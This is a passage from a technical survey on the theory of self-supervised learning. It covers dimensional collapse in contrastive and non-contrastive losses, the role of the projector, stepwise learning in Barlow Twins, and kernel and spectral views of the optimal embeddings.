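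If features evolve independently and take up equal capacity, the best set contains the features that best predict themselves. For stationary Gaussian features with positive regression coefficients, this gives the same ranking as $\rho$, but the two accounts differ when features help predict one another.

Levy and colleagues tested such a case with image sequences containing two photographs and a small light. At each step, one of the photographs changed. The light was red or green at random, and with probability $q$ its colour determined which photograph would change. Otherwise the choice was random. Encoding the colour always takes one bit of capacity. The colour gives no information about which photograph will change at $q=0$, 0.19 bits at $q=0.5$ and one bit at $q=1$. As $q$ rose, a classifier trained on the embeddings identified the light's colour more accurately, even though the next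 colour remained unpredictable.

Levy and colleagues trained these nonlinear networks, which had three-dimensional embeddings, without stop-gradient. They used SIGReg, the regulariser from LeJEPA that pushes embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. The experiments are therefore closer to the assumptions of their proof than to I-JEPA, which relies on stop-gradient and an EMA target.

A second experiment used two pairs of photographs. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied to the other position at the next step, but neither pair helped predict the other. Making copies more reliable in one pair improved its representation and weakened that of the other pair, whose predictability had not changed. Levy and colleagues then enlarged one group from 2 to 16 photographs while keeping the average copying probability the same. The larger group no longer fitted into the embedding, and its photographs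 became harder to identify. When the group reached 16, the network represented the competing pair better, even though each photograph in that pair was less predictable.

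## How linear networks with negative pairs lose dimensions

Negative pairs rule out complete collapse because a loss that pushes different inputs apart is high when all embeddings coincide. But embeddings can be far apart and still lie on a line, so separating inputs does not require every dimension.

Jing and colleagues found nearly empty dimensions in SimCLR's embeddings of ImageNet's validation images after 100 epochs of training with a two-layer projector. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports similarly concentrated spectra for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jing and colleagues traced the loss of dimensions to strong augmentation and the interaction between layers, and derived both effects in linear networks.

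### Augmentation against data variance

Take a single-layer encoder $z=Wx$ and InfoNCE with squared distances in place of cosine similarities. Let $d_i=x_i-x_i'$ be the difference between two views of input $i$, and $d_{ij}=x_i-x_j$ the difference between views of two inputs. The loss for input $i$ is

$$\ell_i=\tfrac12\|Wd_i\|^2+\log\Big(e^{-\|Wd_i\|^2/2}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-\|Wd_{ij}\|^2/2}\Big).$$

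The derivative of $\tfrac12\|Wd\|^2$ with respect to $W$ is $Wdd^\top$. Let $p_{ij}$ be the softmax probability that the loss assigns to $j$ as the partner of $i$, with $p_{ii}$ for the true partner. Averaging over inputs, gradient flow gives

$$\dot W=WX,\qquad X=\mathbb E_i\Big[\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}\,d_{ij}d_{ij}^\top-(1-p_{ii})\,d_id_i^\top\Big].$$

The first term measures variance between inputs and makes the weights grow. The second measures variance between views of the same input and makes the weights shrink.

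Suppose the first term equals 1 in two directions, while the second equals 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. Then $X=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,-0.5)$. If $X$ stays fixed, the weights scale as $e^{0.5t}$ and $e^{-0.5t}$. By $t=4$, one has grown 7.4-fold and the other has fallen to 14% of its starting value. If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the embedding variances differ by a factor of about 3,000.

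Jing and colleagues proved that $W$ loses rank if $X$ is fixed and has a negative eigenvalue. They saw the same loss of rank in a simulation with 16-dimensional inputs and strong augmentation in eight of the dimensions. But $X$ depends on $W$ through the probabilities $p_{ij}$, so the proof does not establish whether $X$ keeps its negative eigenvalue during training.

### Why the noise can cancel

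Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, concluded that strong augmentation alone causes no collapse in this setting. The reason is that negatives are augmented too. Let a direction have data variance $a$ and augmentation variance $c$, with independent noise in every view. Then $d_i$ has variance $2c$ along it and $d_{ij}$ has variance $2a+2c$. The probabilities of the wrong partners sum to $1-p_{ii}$, so both terms of $X$ carry the same total weight. If the direction is independent of the others and its weight $w$ is close to zero, its growth rate is

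$$\mathbb E_i[1-p_{ii}]\,\big[(2a+2c)-2c\big]=2a\,\mathbb E_i[1-p_{ii}].$$

This is positive no matter how strong the augmentation is, so a vanishing weight starts to grow again. The simulation by Jing and colleagues set the two covariances separately, which fits a model where only the positive partner is noisy, whereas SimCLR augments both views. In the model with one noisy view, the bracket becomes $2a-c$, and the direction collapses once $c>2a$.

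Ziyin and colleagues showed that many losses have a common form near $W=0$:

$$\mathcal L\approx-\mathrm{Tr}(WBW^\top)+\kappa\,\mathrm{Tr}(W\Sigma W^\top W\Sigma W^\top)+\text{const}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the augmented data and $\kappa$ is a positive constant, which they set to 1. The loss has no odd powers of $W$ because rotating or reflecting all embeddings leaves it unchanged. For a single direction where $B$ has eigenvalue $b$, the loss is $-bw^2+\kappa(a+c)^2w^4$. If $b$ is positive, $w=0$ is unstable and the minimum is at $w^2=b/(2\kappa(a+c)^2)$. If $b$ is negative, the minimum is at $w=0$ and the direction collapses.

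| Loss | $b$ | Condition for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | $a$ | None, if $a>0$ |
| Spectral contrastive loss | $2a$ | None, if $a>0$ |
| InfoNCE with weight decay $\gamma\|W\|^2$ | $a-\gamma$ | $\gamma>a$ |
| InfoNCE with repulsion multiplied by $\beta<1$ | $\beta a-(1-\beta)c$ | $c>\beta a/(1-\beta)$ |

The spectral contrastive loss rewards large inner products within positive pairs and penalises squared inner products within negative pairs. Ziyin and colleagues give its coefficient as the augmentation variance, but independent noise drops out of the product of two views and leaves $a$. They also omit the $\beta$ in front of $a$ in the last row. For SimCLR, they derive a collapse condition of order $1/N$ by removing the positive pair from the denominator. The softmax weights of the remaining pairs must still sum to one, and once they do, the augmentation variance cancels here too.

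For InfoNCE, stronger augmentation therefore weakens a direction without eliminating it. Ziyin and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 32-dimensional Gaussian data. They also proved that every local minimum of the common form has the highest rank that the positive eigenvalues of $B$ and the network's dimensions allow. Solutions with missing dimensions are saddle points.

*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) shows that embeddings confined to a line receive zero gradient from InfoNCE. Large optimisation steps may carry training to such a state. In the paper's simulation with a learning rate of 1, the repulsion between negative pairs overshot and the embeddings ended up on a line.

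### Competition for a fixed length

SimCLR also normalises its embeddings, which changes the result. Ziyin and colleagues modelled normalisation by fixing the total variance of the embeddings at a value $\rho$, so the variance along one direction can grow only if it shrinks along others.

Let $h=a/(a+c)$ be the share of a direction's variance that comes from the data, and let $\bar h$ be its average over the $m$ surviving directions. With $\kappa=1$, minimising the InfoNCE form under this constraint gives each surviving direction the variance

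$$\frac{\rho}{m}+\frac{h-\bar h}{2}.$$

A direction collapses when this expression is negative, which happens when $h$ falls more than $2\rho/m$ below the average. For unit-length embeddings, a temperature of $\tau$ has the same effect as setting $\rho=1/\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$ and 128 directions, $2\rho/m$ is about 0.16. If the average $h$ is 0.9, a direction collapses once its augmentation variance exceeds roughly a third of its data variance.

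Strong augmentation can remove dimensions even when it does not exceed the data variance. In the simulation by Ziyin and colleagues with normalised outputs, the smallest data variances were about 0.2, and directions collapsed at noise levels well below that.

Losing a direction can help if later tasks do not need it, as Wang and colleagues also found without negative pairs. In a two-feature regression example using the loss with $\beta=0.5$, Ziyin and colleagues found that collapse improved predictions when augmentation targeted the irrelevant feature, but worsened them when the augmentation noise was equal in both directions.

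### Losses without diminishing returns

The fourth-order term in the common form gives each direction diminishing returns, which leaves room for the others. Esser, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Representation Learning Dynamics of Self-Supervised Models*, studied a simpler contrastive loss without such a term:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i u(x_i)^\top\big(u(x_i^-)-u(x_i^+)\big),$$

where $u$ is the embedding and $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the positive and negative partners. For a linear encoder, centred data and independent noise, the expected loss per input is $-\mathrm{Tr}(WA_0W^\top)$, where $A_0$ is the data covariance. Each row $r$ of $W$ produces one embedding coordinate, and all rows follow the same equation, $\dot r=2A_0r$.

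With data variances 1 and 0.5, the two components of every row grow as $e^{2t}$ and $e^t$. By $t=5$, the ratio of the first to the second has increased 148-fold. The rows become nearly parallel, so all coordinates of the embedding carry almost the same information. Esser and colleagues conclude that the output collapses to one dimension, which is correct when one variance is larger than all the others.

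Limiting the largest singular value to 1 helps prevent dimensional collapse because it gives every direction its own limit. Once the strongest direction reaches that limit, the loss can fall further only through the others. Esser and colleagues proved that for a two-layer linear network this constraint is equivalent to requiring orthogonal weight matrices, and that it avoids dimensional collapse. Limiting the sum of the squared weights does not help. A unit of squared weight lowers the loss by the data variance of its direction, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is in the direction with the largest variance.

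They suggest that InfoNCE would also collapse to one dimension because its simplified gradient looks similar. That holds only while the weights are small enough to neglect the fourth-order term. Ziyin and colleagues found full-rank minima, which show that InfoNCE does not need orthogonality constraints in the linear model.

### Two layers and the growth of small singular values

Even when $X$ has only positive eigenvalues, depth can hold some dimensions back. With $W=W_2W_1$, gradient flow becomes

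$$\dot W_1=W_2^\top W_2W_1X,\qquad \dot W_2=W_2W_1XW_1^\top.$$

$W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ stays constant, as in the balance relation without weight decay. If the weights grow large enough, this constant becomes negligible, and the output directions of $W_1$ line up with the input directions of $W_2$. Jing and colleagues proved that the layers align if $X$ stays positive definite and the singular values are distinct. Their proof relies on the weights growing without limit, but InfoNCE with noisy views eventually stops the growth. The layers then align closely only if they start small or nearly balanced.

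Once the layers are aligned, each pair of singular values follows

$$\dot\sigma_1=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,\chi,\qquad\dot\sigma_2=\sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,\chi,$$

where $\chi$ is the value of $X$ along the corresponding input direction. Jing and colleagues argue that small singular values lag behind because each grows in proportion to its own size. But proportional growth at a common rate preserves ratios. Two weights of 0.1 and 0.05 that keep doubling together always differ by a factor of two.

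The ratio widens because each layer multiplies the other's growth rate. If the layers are balanced, their combined strength $s=\sigma_1\sigma_2$ obeys

$$\dot s=2\chi s^2,\qquad s(t)=\frac{s(0)}{1-2\chi s(0)t}.$$

With $\chi=1$, starting strengths of 0.1 and 0.05 become 1.0 and 0.09 at $t=4.5$, so their ratio grows from 2 to 11. If one layer starts much stronger than the other, its strength hardly changes at first, and growth is again nearly proportional. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise identifies balanced initialisation as a critical assumption in earlier work on deep linear networks.

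More layers strengthen the effect. For $n$ balanced layers, $\dot s=n\chi s^{3-2/n}$. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) gives the exponent $2-2/n$ for matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements. The exponent here is larger by one because the contrastive gradient is proportional to $s$. In simulations by Jing and colleagues, a single layer had no collapsed dimensions, and the number grew with depth, with or without ReLU nonlinearities between the layers.

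Unequal values of $\chi$ also make directions grow at different rates, even in one layer. If two directions grow at rates of 1 and 0.5, the ratio of their sizes grows as $e^{0.5t}$.

### When the gap becomes permanent

These equations with a constant $\chi$ let every direction grow forever. In InfoNCE, $\chi$ falls as the weights grow. For independent Gaussian directions and very many negatives, it can be calculated exactly:

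$$\chi(s)=(a+c)(v+v^2)-2c,\qquad v=\frac{1}{1+(a+c)s^2}.$$

It starts at $2a$ and reaches zero at a finite strength, which is about 2.2 for $a=1$ and $c=0.1$. The table shows two such directions that start at strengths 0.1 and 0.05.

| | One layer | Two balanced layers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the weaker direction | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| Ratio when the stronger is halfway to its final strength | 1.2 | 10 |
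| Final ratio | 1 | 1 |

Depth delays the weaker direction but does not eliminate it. Directions emerge one after another, as they do in some kernel models. The embeddings have low rank only if training stops before the later directions emerge.

With a limited number of negatives, the loss itself can stop later directions from growing. In a single layer, a weak direction grows at rate $2a\,\mathbb E_i[1-p_{ii}]$, which depends on how much probability the network still assigns to wrong partners. If the strong directions identify the right partner with probability 0.99, a weak direction grows at 1% of the rate $2a$. The loss is then nearly zero, and the remaining dimensions may stay unused throughout training.

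### DirectCLR

The backbone needs many dimensions for later tasks, and the projector seems to prevent their loss. Jing and colleagues found that SimCLR's 2,048-dimensional backbone output underwent dimensional collapse without a projector but not with one.

The theory of alignment suggested a simpler linear projector. A diagonal matrix should be enough, since the preceding layer can learn any rotation the projector needs. And since training drives the projector towards low rank, it could be low-rank from the start. DirectCLR therefore has no trainable projector and applies InfoNCE to a fixed subset of the backbone's output coordinates. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on the full backbone output after 100 epochs on ImageNet.

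| Projector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Trainable, orthogonal | 52.2 |
| Trainable, diagonal | 60.2 |
| Trainable, linear | 61.1 |
| Fixed, low rank | 62.3 |
| DirectCLR | 62.7 |
| Trainable, two nonlinear layers | 66.5 |

An orthogonal projector, which can only rotate or reflect the embeddings, gives almost no improvement, while a diagonal projector does nearly as well as an unrestricted linear one. Both results fit the theory. The subset of coordinates must stay fixed, since choosing coordinates at random at every step gave only 43.0%.

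The coordinates that DirectCLR leaves out of the loss still carry information. Accuracy fell to 47.9% when the classifier used only the selected coordinates. The backbone, a ResNet-50, adds the input of its last block to that block's output. Gradients from the selected coordinates pass through the block and train all channels of its input, and the addition copies these channels into the full output. The last block thus acts as a nonlinear projector. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse.

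Later work found that the collapse occurs close to the loss. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders trained with and without a projector on three image datasets. Without a projector, the last encoder layer lost dimensions, while the spectrum of the layer before it barely changed.

It is less clear whether a linear projector fully protects the backbone. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) proved that a linear projector of rank $k$ eventually limits the backbone to rank $k$, assuming that optimisation shrinks directions the loss does not use. A nonlinear projector does not impose this limit. But when *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with a linear projector from 512 to 128 dimensions,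 the encoder's output kept an estimated rank of about 512, perhaps because the shrinkage Chaudhry assumes was too weak to matter within an ordinary training run. Stronger augmentation lowered the rank of the projector's weights and raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on the encoder's output.

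## Kernel solutions in which dimensions are learned one at a time

In the contrastive linear models, embedding dimensions can emerge one after another. Simon, Knutins and colleagues solved this process exactly for a simplified form of Barlow Twins in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023). They derived the solution for a linear encoder and then rewrote it in terms of kernels, which extends it to nonlinear networks wide enough for the NTK to stay fixed. The derivation also identifies which of the many zero-loss solutions training reaches.

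### The simplified loss

Take $n$ positive pairs $x_i,x_i'$ and a linear encoder $W$ with $d$ outputs, and let $C$ be the correlation matrix in the Barlow Twins loss. Simon and colleagues set the weight on the off-diagonal terms to 1 (Zbontar and colleagues recommended 0.0051), dropped the normalisation over the batch and averaged $C$ with its transpose. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\|W\Gamma W^\top-I\|_F^2,\qquad \Gamma=\frac1{2n}\sum_i\big(x_ix_i'^\top+x_i'x_i^\top\big).$$

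$\Gamma$ contains all the information about the data. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top\Gamma v$ is the average product of the two views' components along $v$. It is large if inputs vary strongly in that direction and the two views have similar components along it. As in the earlier linear models, independent augmentation noise averages out, leaving the data variance.

With equal weights on all entries of $C$, rotating the embedding space leaves the loss unchanged, as *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) also notes. Minimizing the loss can therefore determine only the subspace that the embedding represents, not its individual coordinates. This ambiguity does not matter if a linear classifier uses the embedding later, because the classifier can undo any rotation.

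### Steps from an aligned start

Gradient flow on this loss is

$$\dot W=4(I-W\Gamma W^\top)W\Gamma.$$

Suppose that the input directions of $W$ start out as $d$ eigenvectors of $\Gamma$. Substitution shows that these directions never change, and that the singular value $s$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\gamma$ follows

$$\dot s=4\gamma s(1-\gamma s^2),\qquad s(t)=\frac{e^{4\gamma t}}{\sqrt{s(0)^{-2}+(e^{8\gamma t}-1)\gamma}}.$$

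The corresponding eigenvalue of $C$ is $q=\gamma s^2$. It obeys $\dot q=8\gamma q(1-q)$, the logistic equation, which describes exponential growth that levels off at 1. It reaches one half when $e^{8\gamma t}=1/q(0)-1$. For a small start this gives the learning time

$$\tau=\frac{-\log\big(s^2(0)\,\gamma\big)}{8\gamma}.$$

With $s(0)=0.001$, a direction with $\gamma=1$ is learned at $t=13.8/8\approx1.7$, and one with $\gamma=0.5$ at $t=14.5/4\approx3.6$. The loss is the sum of $(1-q)^2$ over the modes, so each completed step lowers it by one. In a two-dimensional embedding, the loss is 1.99 at $t=1$, 0.98 at $t=2.5$ and below 0.01 at $t=5$.

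The growth of $q$ from 10% to 90% takes $(\log 81)/(8\gamma)$, which is 0.55 for the first direction and 1.1 for the second. Starting from $s(0)=10^{-6}$ roughly doubles both learning times without lengthening the steps, so the plateau between them becomes more distinct. When eigenvalues are close, their steps overlap. For $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$ at the original starting scale, the learning times differ by only 0.1, so the two steps look like one.

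These plateaus can occur without depth because the loss here depends on products of weights. Zero weights are therefore stationary, and a small weight grows at a rate proportional to its size. By contrast, a linear model trained by least squares has a non-zero gradient at zero weights and starts learning at once.

Complete collapse is thus an equilibrium, but it is unstable if any $\gamma$ is positive. Adding weight decay at rate $\eta$ to the equation would make every mode with $4\gamma<\eta$ shrink to zero and let all others grow from any non-zero start. In the model of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, even a favourable mode shrinks to zero if it starts below a threshold.

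### Directions with zero or negative eigenvalues

If $\gamma=0$, the gradient is zero and the singular value stays at its initial value. *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the part of $W$ in the null space of $\Gamma$ never changes, whether or not the initialization is aligned. With unlimited data, pure augmentation noise has $\gamma=0$, so it stays in the embedding at its initial strength and is weak only if the weights start small.

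If $\gamma<0$, the singular value decays to zero, because any non-zero weight would push an eigenvalue of $C$ below zero, further from 1. Negative eigenvalues arise when two separate networks embed the two views, as in CLIP, which matches images with captions. Simon and colleagues treat the two networks as one model whose pathways share no parameters. If an image feature $u$ and a caption feature $v$ vary together, the combination $(u,v)$ gives matching outputs and has a positive eigenvalue, while $(u,-v)$ gives opposite outputs and has a negative eigenvalue of the same size, so training suppresses it.

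The number of positive eigenvalues limits the rank of the embedding. Each pair contributes at most one positive eigenvalue, so $n$ pairs allow at most $n$ learned dimensions. If only $p<d$ eigenvalues are positive, the loss cannot fall below $d-p$ and the embedding has dimensional collapse, however long training lasts.

Directions with very small positive eigenvalues end with large weights. The final singular value is $\gamma^{-1/2}$, so a direction with $\gamma=0.01$ ends with a weight of 10. In a finite sample, unrelated noise in the two views can produce an eigenvalue of this size by chance, and the model would eventually amplify that noise. The original Barlow Twins divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so enlarging the weights cannot make a weakly correlated coordinate look strongly correlated. The simplified loss omits this normalization, and only the late learning time,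 about 230 in this example, delays the amplification.

### How random starting weights become aligned

In practice, the weights do not start aligned with the eigenvectors of $\Gamma$. But while they are small, the equation reduces to $\dot W\approx4W\Gamma$, so $W\approx W(0)e^{4\Gamma t}$. The component along each eigenvector grows at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the components with the largest eigenvalues soon dominate.

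Because the embedding space can be rotated freely, Simon and colleagues chose coordinates so that coordinate $j$ starts with no weight on the eigenvectors before the $j$-th. Its weight on eigenvector $j$ acts as the singular value $s_j$, and its weights on later eigenvectors are errors that might spoil the alignment. All of coordinate $j$'s weights share the same slowing factor, so when $s_j$ has grown by a factor $G$, the error on a later eigenvector $k$ has grown by a factor $G^{\gamma_k/\gamma_j}$, which is smaller because $\gamma_k<\gamma_j$.

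If the starting weights have size $\alpha$, $s_j$ stops growing after it has increased by a factor of about $1/\alpha$. The error stops growing at the same time, at about $\alpha^{1-\gamma_k/\gamma_j}$. For $\alpha=0.001$ and eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, $s_j$ grows a thousandfold but the error grows only 32-fold, to 0.03. As $\alpha$ tends to zero, so does the error, and the path approaches the path from an aligned start.

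How small $\alpha$ must be depends on the gaps between the eigenvalues of $\Gamma$. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, the error at $\alpha=0.001$ is about 0.5, and reducing it to 0.1 requires $\alpha=10^{-10}$. The aligned solution therefore describes training from ordinary starting weights well only when the eigenvalues are widely spaced.

Simon and colleagues call their argument an informal derivation and conjecture that a formal proof is possible. The argument assumes that the top $d$ eigenvalues are distinct and that the starting weights have full rank on the corresponding eigenvectors. *Harnessing small projectors and multiple views for efficient vision pretraining* (2023) obtains the same power law when the off-diagonal terms have a coefficient other than 1, again for small starting weights.

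In a simulation, Simon and colleagues took two random crops of each of 500 CIFAR-10 images and trained a linear encoder with ten outputs from random weights of size $10^{-7}$. The steps in the loss and the growth of the eigenvalues both matched the theory closely. The prediction used an effective starting value of about $\alpha\sqrt{d-j+1}$ for mode $j$, because each new mode can grow only in the part of the embedding space that earlier modes don't occupy, and this part shrinks by one dimension at every step.

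### The same solution with kernels

The analysis is the same if the encoder is linear in fixed features $\phi(x)$ instead of the raw input. A wide network in the kernel regime is such a model, but it may have infinitely many features, in which case $\Gamma$ cannot be written down. The kernel $k(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ can still be computed, so Simon and colleagues expressed the solution using only kernel values.

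Let $\tilde K$ be the $2n\times2n$ matrix of kernel values between all the training views, and let $P$ be the permutation that swaps each view with its partner. The matrix that replaces $\Gamma$ is

$$K_\Gamma=\frac1{2n}\tilde K^{1/2}P\tilde K^{1/2}.$$

(Simon and colleagues write it in a longer but equivalent form.) If the features of all the views are stacked as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, then $\tilde K=\Phi\Phi^\top$ and $\Gamma=\frac1{2n}\Phi^\top P\Phi$. Moving a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other preserves the non-zero eigenvalues, so $K_\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues and therefore the same learning times.

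If $b_1,\dots,b_d$ are the top eigenvectors of $K_\Gamma$ and $k_x$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training views, the final embedding is

$$f(x)=U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\gamma_1^{-1/2},\dots,\gamma_d^{-1/2}\big)\,[b_1\cdots b_d]^\top\tilde K^{-1/2}k_x,$$

where $U$ is a rotation that depends on the starting weights. The formula applies to new inputs as well as to the training data.

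Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same in the space of features $\phi(x)$, using only kernel values. When the two views of every input are identical, $K_\Gamma$ equals $\tilde K/(2n)$, and the embedding consists of the top kernel principal components, rescaled to equal size. Simon and colleagues therefore propose kernel PCA as the simple model of self-supervised learning, as kernel regression is for supervised learning.

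With distinct views, the method learns features in order of the variance the views share, not their total variance. Suppose feature A has data variance 1 and no augmentation noise, and feature B has data variance 0.5 and noise variance 2. Ordinary kernel PCA on the views would select B first because its total variance is 2.5. The self-supervised model has $\gamma=1$ for A and $0.5$ for B, so it learns A first.

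The comparison is with uncentered kernel PCA because the simplified loss does not subtract the mean. If the features have a large mean, the first learned dimension can be nearly constant across inputs and carry little information, like the constant vector in Tang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model.

In the kernel regime, the hidden features do not adapt to the data, but the embedding still gains structure that the initial kernel lacked. Simon and colleagues describe training as a map from an initial kernel $k(x,x')$ to a final one, $f(x)^\top f(x')$. For wide networks, they assume that the NTK stays fixed under their loss. Esser and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for some self-supervised losses.

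### Which zero-loss solution training finds

The loss is zero whenever $W\Gamma W^\top=I$. $W$ can satisfy this equation with any $d$ eigenvectors of $\Gamma$ that have positive eigenvalues, if the singular value for each eigenvector is $\gamma^{-1/2}$, where $\gamma$ is its eigenvalue. The squared norm of the weights is then the sum of $1/\gamma$ over the chosen eigenvectors.

Suppose that $\Gamma$ has eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and that the embedding has two dimensions. Choosing any two of the three eigenvectors gives zero loss, but the squared norm is $1+2=3$ for the first and second, 11 for the first and third, and 12 for the second and third. From small random weights, training learns the first two by about $t=4$. The third would take until $t=20$, but by then $C$ equals the identity, so the gradient is zero and growth has stopped.

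Simon and colleagues proved that the top $d$ eigenvectors give the smallest norm of all zero-loss solutions, including those not built from single eigenvectors. In the kernel version, the embedding is the zero-loss function with the smallest norm in the kernel's function space. A function's norm in this space is the size of the smallest weights on $\phi$ that produce it. Functions that the architecture can express with small weights therefore have an advantage, even though the loss does not penalize large weights.

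The preference comes from the small random initialization. If the weights start exactly aligned with the first and third eigenvectors, the model never learns the second, and training ends at the solution with squared norm 11.

### Solving for the minimiser directly

Other researchers skipped the training path and asked what minimises the loss. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, treated every possible view as a node in a graph. The edge between $x$ and $x'$ has weight $w_{xx'}$, the probability of drawing the two as a positive pair, and $w_x$ is the total weight at $x$. Approximate the normalised weights by inner products of embeddings:

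$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}}-\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}\,f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2.$$

Expanding the square leaves a constant and two terms. One contains $w_{xx'}$, the probability of a positive pair, and the other contains $w_xw_{x'}$, the probability of two independent views. Together they form the spectral contrastive loss,

$$-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

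Its minimisers are therefore the top eigenvectors of the normalised graph, up to scaling and rotation. These eigenvectors tend to be nearly constant within each densely connected cluster of views, so a linear classifier can separate the clusters.

HaoChen and colleagues used this to bound the classification error. Let $\alpha$ be the error of the best classifier that predicts an input's class from one view, and let $\rho$ measure how hard it is to cut the graph into half as many pieces as the embedding has dimensions. If the embedding has at least twice as many dimensions as there are classes, the classification error is at most of order $\alpha/\rho^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The only requirement on the architecture is that the network can represent at least one minimiser.

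Kiani, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Self-Supervised Learning in the Kernel Regime*, worked with a finite set of $N$ views and a fixed kernel. Let $A$ have a 1 wherever two views form a positive pair. For a variant of the spectral contrastive loss with at least $N$ embedding dimensions, the inner products of the learned embeddings are

$$k^*(x,x')=k_x^\top K^{-1}(I+A)K^{-1}k_{x'}.$$

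For any invertible $K$, the kernel cancels on the training views, and the matrix of inner products between their embeddings is $I+A$. Each view therefore has inner product 1 with itself and its partner and 0 with every other view. The original kernel determines only how the embedding extends to new inputs.

With fewer dimensions, the solution keeps the top eigenvectors of $I+A$. But when views come in pairs, half of the eigenvalues equal 2 and the rest equal 0, so the top ones are tied and the formula does not specify which to keep. Kiani and colleagues also require the least norm in the kernel's function space, which could determine the choice.

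In their experiments with 16 to 256 original digit images, classifier performance depended strongly on the augmentation used to make the pairs. With small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, classifiers that used the learned kernel came close to or surpassed a supervised classifier trained with labels for all the augmented images. With heavy blurring, they did worse than a supervised classifier trained without the augmented images.

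Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues (2023), in *The SSL Interplay*, made the influence of the architecture explicit by adding a penalty on the norm. Take a function $f_i$ of unit size. Let $t_i$ be the average product of its values at two views of one input, and $\|\theta_i\|^2$ the squared norm of the weights that produce it. If the augmentations and the kernel share eigenfunctions, the minimiser of the penalised loss selects the functions with the highest scores

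$$\beta t_i-\lambda\|\theta_i\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on agreement between views and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. At $\beta=1$ the unpenalised loss is the spectral contrastive loss. At $\beta=0$ the augmentations drop out and the result is kernel PCA.

Cabannes and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with three functions. The last column adds the eigenvalue each function would have in the model of Simon and colleagues, $\gamma_i=t_i/\|\theta_i\|^2$.

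| Function | Agreement $t_i$ | Squared norm $\|\theta_i\|^2$ | $\gamma_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| $f_2$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| $f_3$ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 |

With one embedding dimension and $\beta=1$, the highest-scoring function is $f_1$ when $\lambda<1$, $f_2$ when $1<\lambda<2$, and $f_3$ when $2<\lambda<4$. When $\lambda>4$, every score is negative and the embedding collapses to zero. The stepwise model learns $f_3$ first, even though its loss has no penalty.

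The spectral contrastive loss is strictly lower for $f_1$ than for the other two functions, so a weak preference for small weights cannot change which function is chosen. In the simplified Barlow Twins loss, larger weights can make up for weaker agreement, so all three functions reach zero loss and the choice depends only on the norm.

### Equally good optima and the role of the architecture

Suppose a dataset has four photographs, two of dogs and two of cats, and augmentations of different photographs never produce the same view. If every view has the embedding $(1,y)$, with $y=1$ for dogs and $y=-1$ for cats, the spectral contrastive loss is $-2$, the minimum for two dimensions. The loss is also $-2$ if $y=1$ for one dog and one cat and $y=-1$ for the other two animals, but a linear classifier then can't do better than chance at telling dogs from cats.

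*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash et al., 2022) generalised this construction. Suppose that no two inputs share a view, that half of the $N$ inputs belong to each class and that the embedding dimension $d$ is small compared with $N$. Then any embedding has a counterpart whose contrastive loss is no higher but whose classification error is at least $\tfrac12-O(\sqrt{d\log N/N})$. The proof reassigns embeddings among the inputs, which does not change the loss.

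Any guarantee that depends only on the data, the augmentations and the value of the loss must hold for both embeddings, so in this setting it cannot ensure anything better than guessing. The theorem of HaoChen and colleagues remains true, but its bound is useless here because the graph splits into $N$ disconnected pieces.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained networks on such a problem. The inputs were vectors of $\pm1$, the label depended on the first few coordinates, and augmentation shrank the others by a random factor. This shrinking preserves the signs, so a network could in principle recover the whole input from any view.

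| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, ideal | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed, spurious | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network, weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear encoder had the worst loss of the three trained encoders but the best accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues proved that when the label is a single coordinate, a linear encoder must classify well if its loss is close to the lowest a linear encoder can reach.

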